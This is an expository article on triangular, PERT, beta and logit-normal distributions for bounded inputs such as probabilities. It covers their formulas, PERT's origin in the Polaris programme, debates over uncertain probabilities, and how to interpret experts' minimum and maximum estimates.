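# Triangular, PERT, beta and logit-normal distributions for bounded inputs

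## Inputs that cannot leave an interval

Analysts use the triangular, PERT, beta and logit-normal distributions for bounded inputs, which are uncertain quantities that cannot lie outside a known interval. A probability, for example, must lie between 0 and 1. Bounded inputs appear in project schedules, in safety studies of nuclear reactors and in forecasts about artificial intelligence, where a model may need the probability that an AI system causes a disaster or the fraction of research work that AI carries out. All four families of distributions can keep such a quantity inside its interval, but they differ in how much probability they place near the ends, and in some models that difference changes the result considerably.

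A model here means any formula or program that turns input numbers into an output number. When nobody knows an input exactly, an analyst can enter a single best guess, but the output then looks more certain than it is. In *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, Kaplan (1981) proposed the alternative that most forecasters now follow, which is to replace each uncertain number with a distribution and do the arithmetic on the distributions.

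### Reading a distribution

Suppose an expert estimates the probability of an event as "most likely 10%, between 1% and 55%". Many different distributions fit her estimate, because it gives only the peak and the two ends. The table below shows one of them, with shares invented for illustration. It divides the interval into nine slices of equal width and spreads 100% of her belief over them.

| Probability of the event | Share of belief | Cumulative share |
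|---|---|---|
| 1–7% | 16% | 16% |
| 7–13% | 24% | 40% |
| 13–19% | 19% | 59% |
| 19–25% | 14% | 73% |
| 25–31% | 10% | 83% |
| 31–37% | 7% | 90% |
| 37–43% | 5% | 95% |
| 43–49% | 3% | 98% |
| 49–55% | 2% | 100% |

A distribution's support is the interval to which it assigns probability, here 1% to 55%. The last column gives the cumulative probability, which is the probability that the input is at or below a given value. The value at which the cumulative probability reaches 90% is the 90th percentile, here 37%.

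Density is the share of belief per unit of width. The second slice holds 0.24 of the belief in a width of 0.06, so its density is 0.24/0.06 = 4, while the last slice has a density of about 0.33. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. As the slices get thinner, the staircase of densities becomes a smooth curve. The probability of any range is the area under the curve over that range, and the total area is 1.

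### Mode, median and mean

Someone who asks for "the" estimate from such a distribution could mean its mode, median or mean. The mode is the value where the density peaks, the median has half the probability on each side, and the mean is the probability-weighted average. A course text, *Descriptive Statistics*, describes the mean as the point where the shape would balance if it were cut out of card.

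In the table the mode is 10%, the middle of the tallest slice. The median lies in the third slice, at about 16.2%. Multiplying the middle of each slice by its share and adding the results (0.16 × 4% + 0.24 × 10% + 0.19 × 16% and so on) gives a mean of 18.8%. The three differ because the expert's interval extends nine percentage points below the mode and forty-five above it. A small probability far above the mode raises the mean much more than the median and leaves the mode unchanged. So an expert who says "most likely 10%" may hold beliefs whose mean is nearly twice that.

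The same order appears in samples from other skewed distributions. NIST, the US standards institute, drew 10,000 random numbers from an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and falls away to the right. The mode, which NIST took as the middle of the tallest bar, was 0.254, the median 0.684 and the mean 1.001. NIST also sampled a Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric and unbounded, with tails so heavy that the sample ran from roughly −29,000 to 89,000. Its mean was 3.70, although its median was −0.016. Extreme values cannot distort the mean of a bounded input in quite this way, because no value can fall outside the interval.

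### Carrying the distribution through the model

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual way to turn distributions over a model's inputs into a distribution over its output. The computer draws one random value from each input's distribution, runs the model on those values, and records the output, often repeating this many thousands of times. The recorded outputs approximate the output's distribution, and the analyst uses them to estimate its mean and percentiles.

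To draw a value, the computer commonly picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks it up as a percentile in the cumulative column. If the number is 0.73, the table gives a probability of 25%; if it is 0.16, the table gives 7%. A model might multiply the probability of an accident by the resulting loss, which is also uncertain. A first trial might pair 25% with a loss of $4 million and record $1 million, and a second might pair 7% with $10 million and record $0.7 million. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a standard guide to the procedure for metrologists (measurement scientists), covers models with any number of inputs and a single output.

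Monte Carlo simulation does not improve its inputs. If an input's support stops at 55%, no trial will use 60%, however many trials the analyst runs.

### Logical bounds and judged bounds

Some bounds hold by definition. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and so does the fraction of a laboratory's research tasks that AI performs. An unbounded distribution can produce values outside these bounds. For example, a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 10% and standard deviation 10% puts about 16% of its probability below zero, so a simulation that uses it for a probability will regularly draw negative values. Discarding those draws or setting them to zero changes the distribution and raises its mean above the 10% the analyst chose.

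Other bounds are matters of judgment, such as the longest that a task could take, or both ends of "between 1% and 55%". An expert who gives that range presumably does not think that 56% is impossible in the way that 101% is. Yet an analyst who makes 55% the upper limit of the distribution gives every higher value a probability of zero, and by Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence) no evidence can then raise it. Measurement scientists know this problem, and the same guide, reissued by the international body for legal metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), treats flat distributions with inexact limits separately.

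The running example has both judged bounds, 1% and 55%, and logical bounds, 0 and 1. Triangular and PERT distributions normally cover only the interval between the judged bounds. Beta and logit-normal distributions cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. The logit-normal does this by putting a normal distribution on the log-odds, a rescaling of probability that has no upper or lower limit.

### A coin of unknown bias

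When the bounded input is itself a probability, its distribution is a probability distribution over a probability. To make sense of this, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, separate two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 tosses. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, and they define its scale with a lottery. Holding a probability of 0.632 means being as confident as one would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. One can then be uncertain about a frequency and express that uncertainty with a probability curve. For a coin, the curve covers the possible shares of heads, and someone could find the actual share by tossing the coin 10,000 times.

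The curve also settles how confident to be about the very next toss. Imagine a bag of 100 bent coins made up according to the table: 16 of them land heads 4% of the time, 24 land heads 10% of the time, 19 land heads 16% of the time, and so on to the last two, which land heads 52% of the time. Someone draws a coin blindly and tosses it once. The chance of heads is the chance of drawing each kind of coin times that kind's chance of heads, summed over the kinds:

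P(heads) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₉p₉ = 18.8%

where each w is a share from the table and each p the middle of a slice. This is the same sum that gave the mean. For a smooth density f the sum becomes an integral, P(heads) = ∫ p f(p) dp, and the result is the same: the probability of the next single event is the mean of the distribution over its probability. The mode, 10%, would be the wrong number to bet on.

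*Higher Order Probabilities* (Kyburg 2013), a 1987 workshop paper that went online much later, defends the rule with a betting argument. Anyone who breaks the rule has to accept a set of bets that is sure to lose him money. Suppose the owner of the bag believes the table but prices heads at its mode, so he charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. By the table, a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is of the second kind and also lands heads is worth 0.24 × 0.10 = 2.4 cents, and the nine such tickets are together worth 18.8 cents. A bettor buys the first ticket from him and sells him the other nine at these prices. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the owner loses 8.8 cents.

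### The objection about one-off events

The nine tickets in that argument pay out only if somebody can examine the coin and see which kind it was. For an event that happens once or never, there may be no coin to examine. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as an example of a one-shot situation, where probability can only be a degree of confidence in success. If the expert's 10% already expresses her confidence, a distribution around it seems to express her confidence in that confidence. Kaplan and Garrick concede that the question, put in that form, seems "undefined and unanswerable". Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty About Probability*, count the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti among the well-known theorists who rejected such distributions.

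*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl 2013), which dates from the 1980s, sets out the case against giving a probability its own distribution. Probabilities traditionally belong to statements that someone could check. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is 1 or 0, and no observation can show whether the right figure beforehand was 8% or 30%. Counting doesn't help either, because one would have to count how often a given proportion occurs. And if a probability reports a state of mind, a person has only one such state about the event at a time. The spread also makes no difference to a single bet, since a person would bet the same way on a two-stage lottery as on the equivalent one-stage lottery.

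Kaplan and Garrick's own solution is to imagine taking the proposed course of action many times and counting how often the bad outcome follows. The distribution then describes uncertainty about that imagined count. This works well for a reactor, which resembles other reactors. For a unique event, it is less clear what to keep the same in each imagined repetition, and the count depends on that choice.

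Pearl's reply does not depend on repetition, and he takes it from de Finetti himself. Being unsure of a probability means knowing of circumstances, which he calls contingencies, that are fairly likely to hold and would change the probability substantially if they did. His example is a football match. The chance of a win depends on whether a star player is suspended (probability 0.6), whether the field is dry (0.7) and whether the players get a bonus (0.2). With the star absent, a wet field and no bonus, the team wins with probability 0.4, and each favourable change adds 0.1. Across the eight combinations, there is a 14% chance that the right figure is 0.4, 47% for 0.5, 33% for 0.6 and 6% for 0.7. The mean is 0.53, which is the probability to bet on now, and the standard deviation is 0.078. If the fan then learns that the star will play and hears a forecast that favours rain, the mean rises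 to about 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063.

On this account, the distribution over a one-off probability describes where the estimate might move as we learn more, and every part of it refers to ordinary events. The account also suggests asking the expert in the running example what would take her estimate down to 1% and what would take it up to 55%. She should be able to name something for each. *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention* (2013), a companion to Pearl's paper, describes a procedure of this kind, in which the interviewer asks which events influence the uncertain one and computes its probability from them.

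A drawback of this reply is that the spread depends on which contingencies one counts. Pearl reports de Finetti's warning that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any distribution one likes around the same mean. If a bell will ring when a coin lands heads, learning whether it rang moves the probability of heads to 0 or 1, yet nobody feels less sure of the 50% on hearing that the bell exists. Pearl therefore leaves out consequences of the event and counts its direct causes, along with rival causes of any evidence already observed. Even so, he grants that a finer description of the causes gives a wider distribution; with enough physical detail, the outcome of every coin toss would be nearly certain. Two experts who give the same mean but very different ranges may have different lists of causes in mind.

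Pearl and Kyburg both conclude that probability theory needs no special machinery for second-order probabilities, because one joint distribution over the contingencies and the event already contains them. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates the point in modern terms: the probability of an event is the average of a variable that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a "probability of a probability" concerns the same average taken under different conditions. This is an argument against extra notation, so analysts can still summarize an uncertain probability with a distribution.

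The spread of a distribution over an unknown probability matters when more than one outcome depends on that probability. Pearl describes a faulty machine that makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. The next toss of a coin from this machine has a 50% chance of heads, like a toss of an ordinary coin. But two tosses of the same coin from the machine will differ only 1% of the time, compared with 50% for an ordinary coin. A forum post, *stats4ea uncertain probabilities*, applies the same reasoning to two friends deciding whether to meet when either might carry a disease. If their shared unknown probability of having it is probably near 0 or near 1, they most likely both have the disease or both lack it, and meeting does little harm. If the probability is certainly somewhere in the middle, one may well infect the other.

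The spread also affects whether to act now or find out more. Pearl uses an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based on the clinic's usual rate. The doctor may not want to decide yet, because a few questions could change the figure a lot. If the figure is still 10% after the questions, the doctor may reasonably go ahead with an endoscopy, since further questions would hardly change it.

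## Triangular and PERT distributions: a curve from three numbers

The expert in the running example gave a minimum of 1%, a most likely value of 10% and a maximum of 55%. Forecasters call this a three-point estimate. To run a simulation, an analyst needs a full probability curve, and the triangular and PERT distributions are two standard ways to build one from these three numbers alone. For this expert, the triangular distribution has a mean of 22% and the PERT distribution has a mean of 16%.

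### Three estimates for the Polaris programme

The practice of asking for three numbers spread from the US Navy's programme to build the Polaris missile. In January 1958 the Navy's Special Projects Office began a study with the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton and the missile builder Lockheed. They called it PERT, at first short for Program Evaluation Research Task and later for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Managers had perhaps 5,000 events to follow, and much of the work was research that nobody had done before. Engineers told the team the only realistic way to estimate such work was to give a range of times. The critical path method, a scheduling technique that uses a single duration for each task, came from industry. According to *Project network models past, present, and future*, Walker of Du Pont and Kelley of Remington Rand produced it in 1957.

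The U.S. Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains how the team turned ranges of task times into a schedule. An interviewer asked the person doing or supervising a task for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic time. The team did not want to use the most likely time as the average, because they thought tasks overrun it more often than they beat it. In the estimates they had already collected, the most likely time was often closer to the optimistic end, which supported this view.

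To get an average, the team needed a curve. They chose the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on a fixed interval, and admitted that the choice was "dictated by intuition" because they had no data on how long such tasks take. They put the peak at the most likely time and the ends at the optimistic and pessimistic times. They also set the standard deviation to one sixth of the range, on the rough rule that a single-peaked distribution is about six standard deviations wide. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. Its square, the variance, is the average squared distance from the mean.)

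These conditions single out one beta distribution, but finding its mean involves solving a cubic equation, and the team would have had to do that for every task. They solved it for a handful of positions of the peak, saw that the answers lay close to a straight line, and used the line instead. With a for the minimum, m for the mode and b for the maximum, it is

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues (1959) described the method in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, and its statistics puzzled readers from the start. Clark, a co-author, wrote a two-page note, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962), because analysts kept asking where the article's statements about the distribution had come from.

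PERT spread quickly anyway. *PERT*, by the consultancy Mosaic Projects, records that the Navy issued a specification to encourage industry to use the method. The Defense Department came to require it of its major contractors. PERT lost popularity as a management system in the late 1960s, but people kept using its three estimates and formula. The scheduling documentation for SAS, a statistical software package, still describes how to combine a user's pessimistic, optimistic and modal durations in a weighted average.

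### From formulas to simulation

The 1958 method needed only a mean and a variance for each task. It added the means along the longest path through the project and treated the total as roughly normal. This ignores the extra delay where paths meet. Suppose two tasks run side by side, each expected to take 12 months with a standard deviation of one month, and the next step needs both. The later task will finish after about 12.5 months on average, but the method gives 12. The U.S. Navy team knew this and guessed that the bias for the whole programme might be a couple of months.

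Monte Carlo simulation removes that bias because each trial draws a duration for every task, which requires a complete distribution, and then finds the longest path again. In *Project Makespan Estimation*, Naldi and Flamini (2017) write that simulations have used triangular and normal distributions in place of PERT's beta. In an early study they cite, Van Slyke found that about 10,000 trials were needed to estimate a project's expected duration with 95% accuracy. For a project with 200 tasks, the study's running times on an IBM 7090 were 20 minutes with triangular durations and 5 minutes with uniform (flat) ones. By Naldi and Flamini's figures, a good laptop in 2017 was about two million times faster, so running time is no longer a reason to avoid any of these distributions.

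They also describe a test by Yao and Chu on 20 project networks of 135 tasks each, in which the standard PERT calculation misjudged the mean duration by 24% on average. The task durations were normal, exponential or uniform, so the error reflects the whole PERT calculation and cannot show how well a beta curve describes a single task.

### The triangular distribution

The triangular distribution joins the three numbers with straight lines. Its density rises from zero at the minimum to a peak at the mode and falls back to zero at the maximum. The area under it must equal 1, and a triangle's area is half its width times its height, so the peak has height 2/(b − a). The density is

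f(x) = 2(x − a) / ((b − a)(m − a)) for x between a and m

f(x) = 2(b − x) / ((b − a)(b − m)) for x between m and b

The cumulative probability is

F(x) = (x − a)² / ((b − a)(m − a)) for x between a and m

F(x) = 1 − (b − x)² / ((b − a)(b − m)) for x between m and b

The mean of the triangular distribution is the average of the three numbers, (a + m + b)/3, and the variance is (a² + m² + b² − am − ab − mb)/18.

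For the running example, the peak has height 2/0.54 = 3.7 and the mean is (1% + 10% + 55%)/3 = 22%. The variance is 0.01395, so the standard deviation is 11.8 percentage points. The probability of a value below 28% is 1 − 0.27²/(0.54 × 0.45) = 70%.

A computer can run that last calculation backwards, from a cumulative probability u to a value. Above the mode, the value is b − √((1 − u)(b − a)(b − m)), so u = 0.70 gives 28%. A random draw therefore needs only one random number and one square root.

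The cumulative probability at the mode is (m − a)/(b − a), the fraction of the range that lies below the mode. In the example, this is 9/54, or one sixth. An expert who accepts the triangular distribution therefore accepts a five in six chance that the true value is higher than her most likely value, and an analyst could usefully ask her whether she believes that.

### The PERT distribution

The PERT distribution is a beta distribution stretched to run from a to b, with shape parameters

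α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a)

β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

and density

f(x) = (x − a)^(α−1) (b − x)^(β−1) / (B(α, β)(b − a)^(α+β−1))

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the area equal 1. α and β always add up to 6. This choice of parameters turns the Navy's approximation into an exact result. On the interval from 0 to 1, a beta distribution has mean α/(α + β), which here is α/6. Stretching it to the interval from a to b gives

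mean = a + (b − a)α/6 = (a + 4m + b)/6

variance = (mean − a)(b − mean)/7

In the running example, α = 1 + 4 × 9/54 = 1.67 and β = 1 + 4 × 45/54 = 4.33. The mean is (1% + 40% + 55%)/6 = 16%, and the variance is 0.15 × 0.39/7 = 0.00836, for a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The PERT curve peaks at the same place as the triangle but higher, at a density of 4.4. It then curves down to the maximum, whereas the triangle falls in a straight line. The PERT distribution puts 30% of the probability below 10%, compared with 17% for the triangular.

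The PERT distribution's cumulative probability has no simple formula, so software calculates it numerically. This used to be a practical reason to prefer the triangular distribution, but it hardly matters now.

The difference of six percentage points in the mean matters when the input is a probability, because the mean is the probability to use for a single event. If the event would cause a loss of $4 million, the expected loss is $880,000 under the triangular distribution and $640,000 under the PERT, though the expert's estimates are the same.

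### Two rules that rarely agree

The original PERT method sets each task's mean to (a + 4m + b)/6 and its standard deviation to (b − a)/6. Textbooks often teach both formulas together with the beta distribution, but in general no beta distribution on [a, b] with mode m satisfies both. On a known interval, a beta distribution has only two free parameters, while the mode, mean and standard deviation impose three conditions.

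For the PERT distribution as defined above, it is easy to find where the conditions meet. Let r be the position of the mode along the range, from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum. The mean lies at position (1 + 4r)/6, so the variance, as a fraction of the squared range, is (1 + 4r)(5 − 4r)/252. Setting this equal to 1/36 gives

8r² − 8r + 1 = 0

with solutions r = 0.146 and r = 0.854. Only when the mode lies 14.6% or 85.4% of the way along the range does the PERT distribution have a standard deviation of one sixth of the range. A mode exactly halfway also satisfies both rules, but with a narrower beta distribution whose α and β are both 4, where the PERT distribution has 3 and 3.

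The next table shows the size of the disagreement, with all values given as a share of the range. The second column gives the means the Navy team calculated from the cubic equation. The third gives their straight-line approximation, which is also the exact mean of the PERT distribution. If the one-sixth rule held, every value in the last column would be 16.7%.

| Position of the mode | Mean, original recipe | Mean, (a + 4m + b)/6 | Standard deviation, PERT distribution |
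|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.5% | 16.7% | 14.1% |
| 12.5% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 16.4% |
| 25% | 32.3% | 33.3% | 17.8% |
| 37.5% | 40.8% | 41.7% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 18.9% |

The means differ by about one percent of the range or less unless the mode is very near an end. The standard deviations differ more, by about 13% of their value when the mode is in the middle and 15% when it is at an end. In the running example, the mode is 16.7% of the way along the range, which is close to a point where the two methods agree. The PERT distribution has a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of 9.1 points, while solving the original cubic gives a mean of 15.8% and the one-sixth rule gives a standard deviation of 9.0 points.

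An analyst who reports "the PERT standard deviation" should therefore say which rule produced it. In a simulation, the distribution used for the draws determines the standard deviation.

### Why the mode counts four times

The 4 in the formula came from fitting a line to a curve, and that curve depended on an intuitive choice of distribution family and a rough rule about the distribution's width. The U.S. Navy team acknowledged this. They noted that the formula places the mean one third of the way from the mode to the midpoint of the range, and considered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth would be better. One third seemed reasonable to them, but they planned to make the fraction an adjustable setting in the computer program, try different values, and reconsider the choice as they learned how long tasks really took.

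In the running example, the midpoint of the range is 28%, which is 18 points above the mode of 10%. The PERT mean always lies a third of the way from the mode to the midpoint, which here is 16%. The triangular mean always lies two thirds of the way, at 22%.

The modified PERT distribution makes the weight adjustable again. It replaces the 4 in α and β with a number λ (lambda), so that

mean = (a + λm + b)/(λ + 2)

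variance = (mean − a)(b − mean)/(λ + 3)

With λ = 0 the curve is flat and the middle number has no effect. As λ grows, probability concentrates around the mode. The Navy team's alternatives of a half, a quarter and a tenth correspond to λ = 2, 6 and 18. The table applies the first two to the running example.

| Distribution | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Probability below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
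| Triangular | 22.0% | 20.1% | 11.8 points | 17% |
| Modified PERT, λ = 2 | 19.0% | 17.4% | 11.4 points | 26% |
| PERT, λ = 4 | 16.0% | 14.6% | 9.1 points | 30% |
| Modified PERT, λ = 6 | 14.5% | 13.3% | 7.8 points | 33% |

A modified PERT with λ = 1 has the same mean as the triangular distribution for any three numbers, but a different shape. The analyst can adjust λ to control how strongly the curve favours the mode, but must then justify a fourth number that the expert did not supply.

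The modified PERT is also used outside project management. *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu, 2024) lists it among the default distributions in software from the European Food Safety Authority, which toxicologists use to estimate the dose of a chemical that produces a given change in response.

### The early criticisms

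Most of the objections to PERT appeared within a few years of its publication. Murray (1963), in *Consideration of PERT assumptions*, questioned the beta distribution, the one-sixth rule and the calculation along a single longest path. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, gave a fuller mathematical treatment. For individual tasks, they examined the errors that could come from assuming a beta distribution, from the formulas for the mean and standard deviation, and from the engineers' imprecise estimates.

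The choice of the beta distribution is the hardest of these to defend on evidence, and the running example shows how much it can affect the mean. A curve with its peak at 10% could be almost flat from there to 55%, with hardly any probability below 10%, which would put its mean close to 32.5%. Or it could be almost flat from 1% to 10%, with very little probability above, which would put its mean close to 5.5%. If we know only the two ends and that there is a single peak at 10%, the mean can be anywhere between these values. Both 16% and 22% are reasonable, but the three numbers don't determine which is right.

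*Another Look at the PERT Assumptions* chooses the curve using maximum entropy, a principle from information theory that selects the distribution that assumes the least beyond what one has specified. The result is a normal distribution cut off at both ends, though someone still has to decide what to specify.

The Navy team defended its method by arguing that the shape of any one task's distribution matters little in a long schedule. The total of many independent durations is roughly normal whatever their separate shapes, so the calculation needs only each task's mean and variance, and the beta distribution served only to estimate those. This is a good argument for a schedule with hundreds of tasks, as long as the means are not all wrong in the same direction. It doesn't apply to a model with one uncertain probability, or a few multiplied together, because there is no long sum to smooth out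 the shapes.

The conflict between the rules for the mean and the variance drew attention early. Grubbs (1962), in *Attempts to Validate Certain PERT Statistics or 'Picking on PERT'*, worked out which beta distributions justify the PERT means and variances and found the conditions "rather restrictive". Donaldson (1965), in *The Estimation of the Mean and Variance of a "PERT" Activity Time*, proposed that the engineer estimate the mean directly in place of one of the usual numbers. The three estimates then determine how lopsided the curve is, which removes an assumption hidden in the standard method. However, most people find a mean harder to estimate than a most likely value. Modern PERT distributions avoid the conflict more simply, by keeping the rule for the mean and dropping the one-sixth rule.

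The triangular distribution is more sensitive to errors in the estimated minimum and maximum, while the PERT distribution is more sensitive to errors in the mode. Suppose the expert's maximum should have been 70% instead of 55%. The triangular mean rises from 22% to 27%, and the PERT mean from 16% to 18.5%. If instead her most likely value should have been 15%, the triangular mean rises by 1.7 points, to 23.7%, and the PERT mean by 3.3 points, to 19.3%.

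Keefer and Verdini (1993), in *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, concluded that the problem lay partly in what the analyst asks for. They recommend approximations that also use three points, but ones that people can assess more reliably than those in the PERT formulas. When all the inputs are accurate, these approximations estimate the mean and variance of beta distributions several orders of magnitude more accurately than the PERT formulas do. This comparison assumes that the true distribution is a beta, so it doesn't show whether a beta is the right curve.

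### When analysts defend each one

Analysts mostly defend the triangular distribution as convenient and transparent. When there is little data, an expert can look at a triangle and see what the analyst has assumed, and anyone can check the mean with a pocket calculator. GAO's *Common Probability Distributions*, part of a cost-estimating guide from the US Government Accountability Office, calls the triangular distribution intuitive and easy to understand. The guide lists it for schedule uncertainty, and also for technical uncertainty because it works for any system architecture or design. GAO notes that analysts usually cannot get a beta distribution's shape parameters from interviews.

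GAO lists the absolute end points as a drawback of the triangular distribution, but adds that they are not a limitation in practice because analysts use the distribution in a simulation. This reasoning is fair for a budget with many cost items, where a value slightly beyond one item's maximum would hardly change the total. It is weaker for a single probability, because no number of trials will produce a value above the maximum. The PERT distribution has the same drawback, and both distributions depend on what the expert meant by "minimum" and "maximum".

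The usual argument for the PERT distribution is that experts know the most likely value better than the extremes, so that value deserves more weight. The curve is also smooth, without the triangle's sharp corner at the mode, and it avoids GAO's objection to the beta distribution because its shape parameters are calculated from three numbers that people can supply. But an expert may have a firm idea of how bad things could get and only a vague one of what is most likely, and then a weight of 4 on the mode is hard to justify.

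Project managers still disagree about whether to use the plain average of the three numbers or the PERT weighted mean. Smith (2026), in *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities*, argues that nobody can know which is more accurate for a particular task until the task is over. For a one-off probability, even the outcome cannot show whether 16% or 22% was the better figure. The Navy team's plan to run the model with several weights is still sensible, because if the output barely changes between λ = 2 and λ = 6, the choice of 4 matters little.

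## What experts mean by a minimum and a maximum

The triangular and PERT distributions give no probability to values outside the expert's minimum and maximum, and very little to values just inside them. In the running example, the chance of a value between 50% and 55% is about 1% under the triangular distribution and about 1 in 10,000 under the PERT. The ends are thin even when the distributions are symmetric, with the lowest tenth of the range holding 2% of the probability in the triangular and 0.9% in the PERT. But an expert who says "between 1% and 55%" may only mean that a value outside this range would surprise her.

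What an expert means by a minimum or maximum depends partly on how the interviewer asks. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) gives a typical script, in which the interviewer asks for the most likely value, then how high the quantity could "reasonably" be, then how low it could "possibly" be. An expert who listens closely will give a loose upper limit and a strict lower one, and the analyst will then fit a triangular distribution that treats both as the same kind of limit.

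Some interviewers deliberately avoid asking for absolute limits. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues ask groups of experts for "plausible" or "realistic" bounds, because people who hear a stricter word may answer 0 and 1 for a probability, which is correct but uninformative. They also ask for the bounds before the best guess, so that each expert thinks about extreme cases before settling on a central number. The true value may well fall outside bounds collected this way, so they don't belong at the ends of a triangular distribution.

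### Reading the limits as percentiles

A common correction is to treat the stated limits as percentiles and calculate the ends of the distribution from them. For a symmetric triangular distribution of width 1, the probability within a distance x of the minimum is 2x², for x up to one half. If the stated minimum and maximum are really the 10th and 90th percentiles, then 2x² = 0.1 and x = 0.224. The stated range leaves out that much at each end and covers only 0.553 of the full width, so the full range is 1/0.553 = 1.81 times as wide as the stated one. In general the factor is 1/(1 − √(2p)), where p is the probability below the stated minimum. For the 5th and 95th percentiles it is 1.46.

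A lopsided triangle needs two equations. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, give them for the 5th and 95th percentiles. With L and H for the stated limits, m for the mode, and a and b for the unknown ends,

(L − a)² = 0.05 (b − a)(m − a)

(b − H)² = 0.05 (b − a)(b − m)

A computer solves these by trial and improvement. The table shows the results for the running example and the same calculation for the 10th and 90th percentiles.

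| Meaning of "between 1% and 55%" | Minimum of the triangle | Maximum | Mean | Probability below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 1% | 55% | 22.0% | 0% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −7.1% | 70.3% | 24.4% | 3.8% |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | −14.2% | 81.0% | 25.6% | 8.7% |

The new maximum of 70% is reasonable, but the new minimum of −7% is impossible for a probability. Discarding the negative draws, which is equivalent to cutting the triangle at zero and scaling up the rest, changes the percentiles that the calculation had matched. The 5th percentile moves from 1% to 3.6%, the 95th moves slightly to 55.3%, and the mean rises to 25.4%. The chance of a value below 1% is now only 1.2%, instead of the 5% implied by the expert's limits. Setting the negative draws to zero keeps both percentiles, but it implies a 3.8% chance that the event is impossible.

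Fixing the minimum at zero doesn't work either. A triangular distribution that starts at zero, peaks at 10% and has its 95th percentile at 55% has only 0.14% of its probability below 1%. Its density rises in a straight line from zero to the peak, which leaves too little area near zero. No triangular distribution that stays within the possible values can have its mode at 10% and its 5th and 95th percentiles at 1% and 55%.

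The PERT distribution has to stretch even further because its ends are thinner. Reading 1% and 55% as the 5th and 95th percentiles gives a minimum of about −3% and a maximum of about 100%. This raises the PERT mean by seven points, from 16% to 23%, which is slightly more than the six-point difference between the original PERT and triangular means.

Cost estimators have had the same problem at the lower end. In *A Step-Wise Approach to Elicit Triangular Distributions*, Greenberg (2013), a NASA cost analyst, describes a training exercise about a morning commute. The interviewer asks for a low and a high value, and then for the chance that the truth falls outside each. The expert first chooses probabilities for "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", here 10% and 1%. In the first round, the expert gives a low of 42 minutes, a most likely value of 55 and a high of 80, with a 30% chance of a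 shorter trip than the low and a 10% chance of a longer one than the high. The triangle that fits these answers runs from about 2 minutes to 101, and 2 minutes is implausibly short for a commute that most likely takes 55.

Greenberg's remedy is to question the expert a second time. Before this second round, the expert lists what could delay the trip, such as accidents, bad weather and a late departure, and scores how much each one matters. He then describes a best and a worst case. His answers become 40 and 90 minutes, with a 1% chance of a shorter trip and a 30% chance of a longer one. The fitted triangle runs from 35 to 144 minutes and has a mean of 78, whereas a triangle with a minimum of 40, a mode of 55 and a maximum of 90 would have a mean of 62. The second round produced a believable minimum because the expert reconsidered how often the trip would be shorter than that. An analyst who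 gets −7% for a probability could ask the expert the same question again.

Greenberg prefers the PERT distribution in most cases but the triangular when the expert seems overconfident, because the triangular exaggerates the mean, which compensates for the overconfidence. This may work on average, but it relies on two errors cancelling without checking that they are the same size.

### How far the curves miss

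Experts who do give absolute limits cause a different problem. Keefer and Bodily tested formulas on 78 beta distributions, some symmetric and some very lopsided, each covering the interval from 0 to 1. They assumed that the expert reports every number perfectly, so any error came from the formula. The table gives the average size of the errors, as a percentage of the true value, for six of the formulas.

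| Method | Numbers it uses | Average error in the mean | Average error in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | Mode and absolute ends | 95.5% | 1,040% |
| Original PERT formulas | Mode and absolute ends | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangular, with its ends solved as above | Mode, 5th and 95th percentiles | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Triangular, with the percentiles as its ends | Mode, 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.3% | 54.2% |
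| Two triangles back to back at the median | Median, 5th and 95th percentiles | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | Median, 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.02% | 0.5% |

True limits can cause larger errors than loose ones, as one of the 78 distributions shows. It has shape parameters 2 and 60, a mode of 1.7% and a mean of 3.2%, and 95% of its probability lies below 7.5%. An expert with these beliefs who answered the question literally would give a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100%. With those limits and the mode, the triangular distribution gives a mean of 34% and the PERT formula gives 18%.

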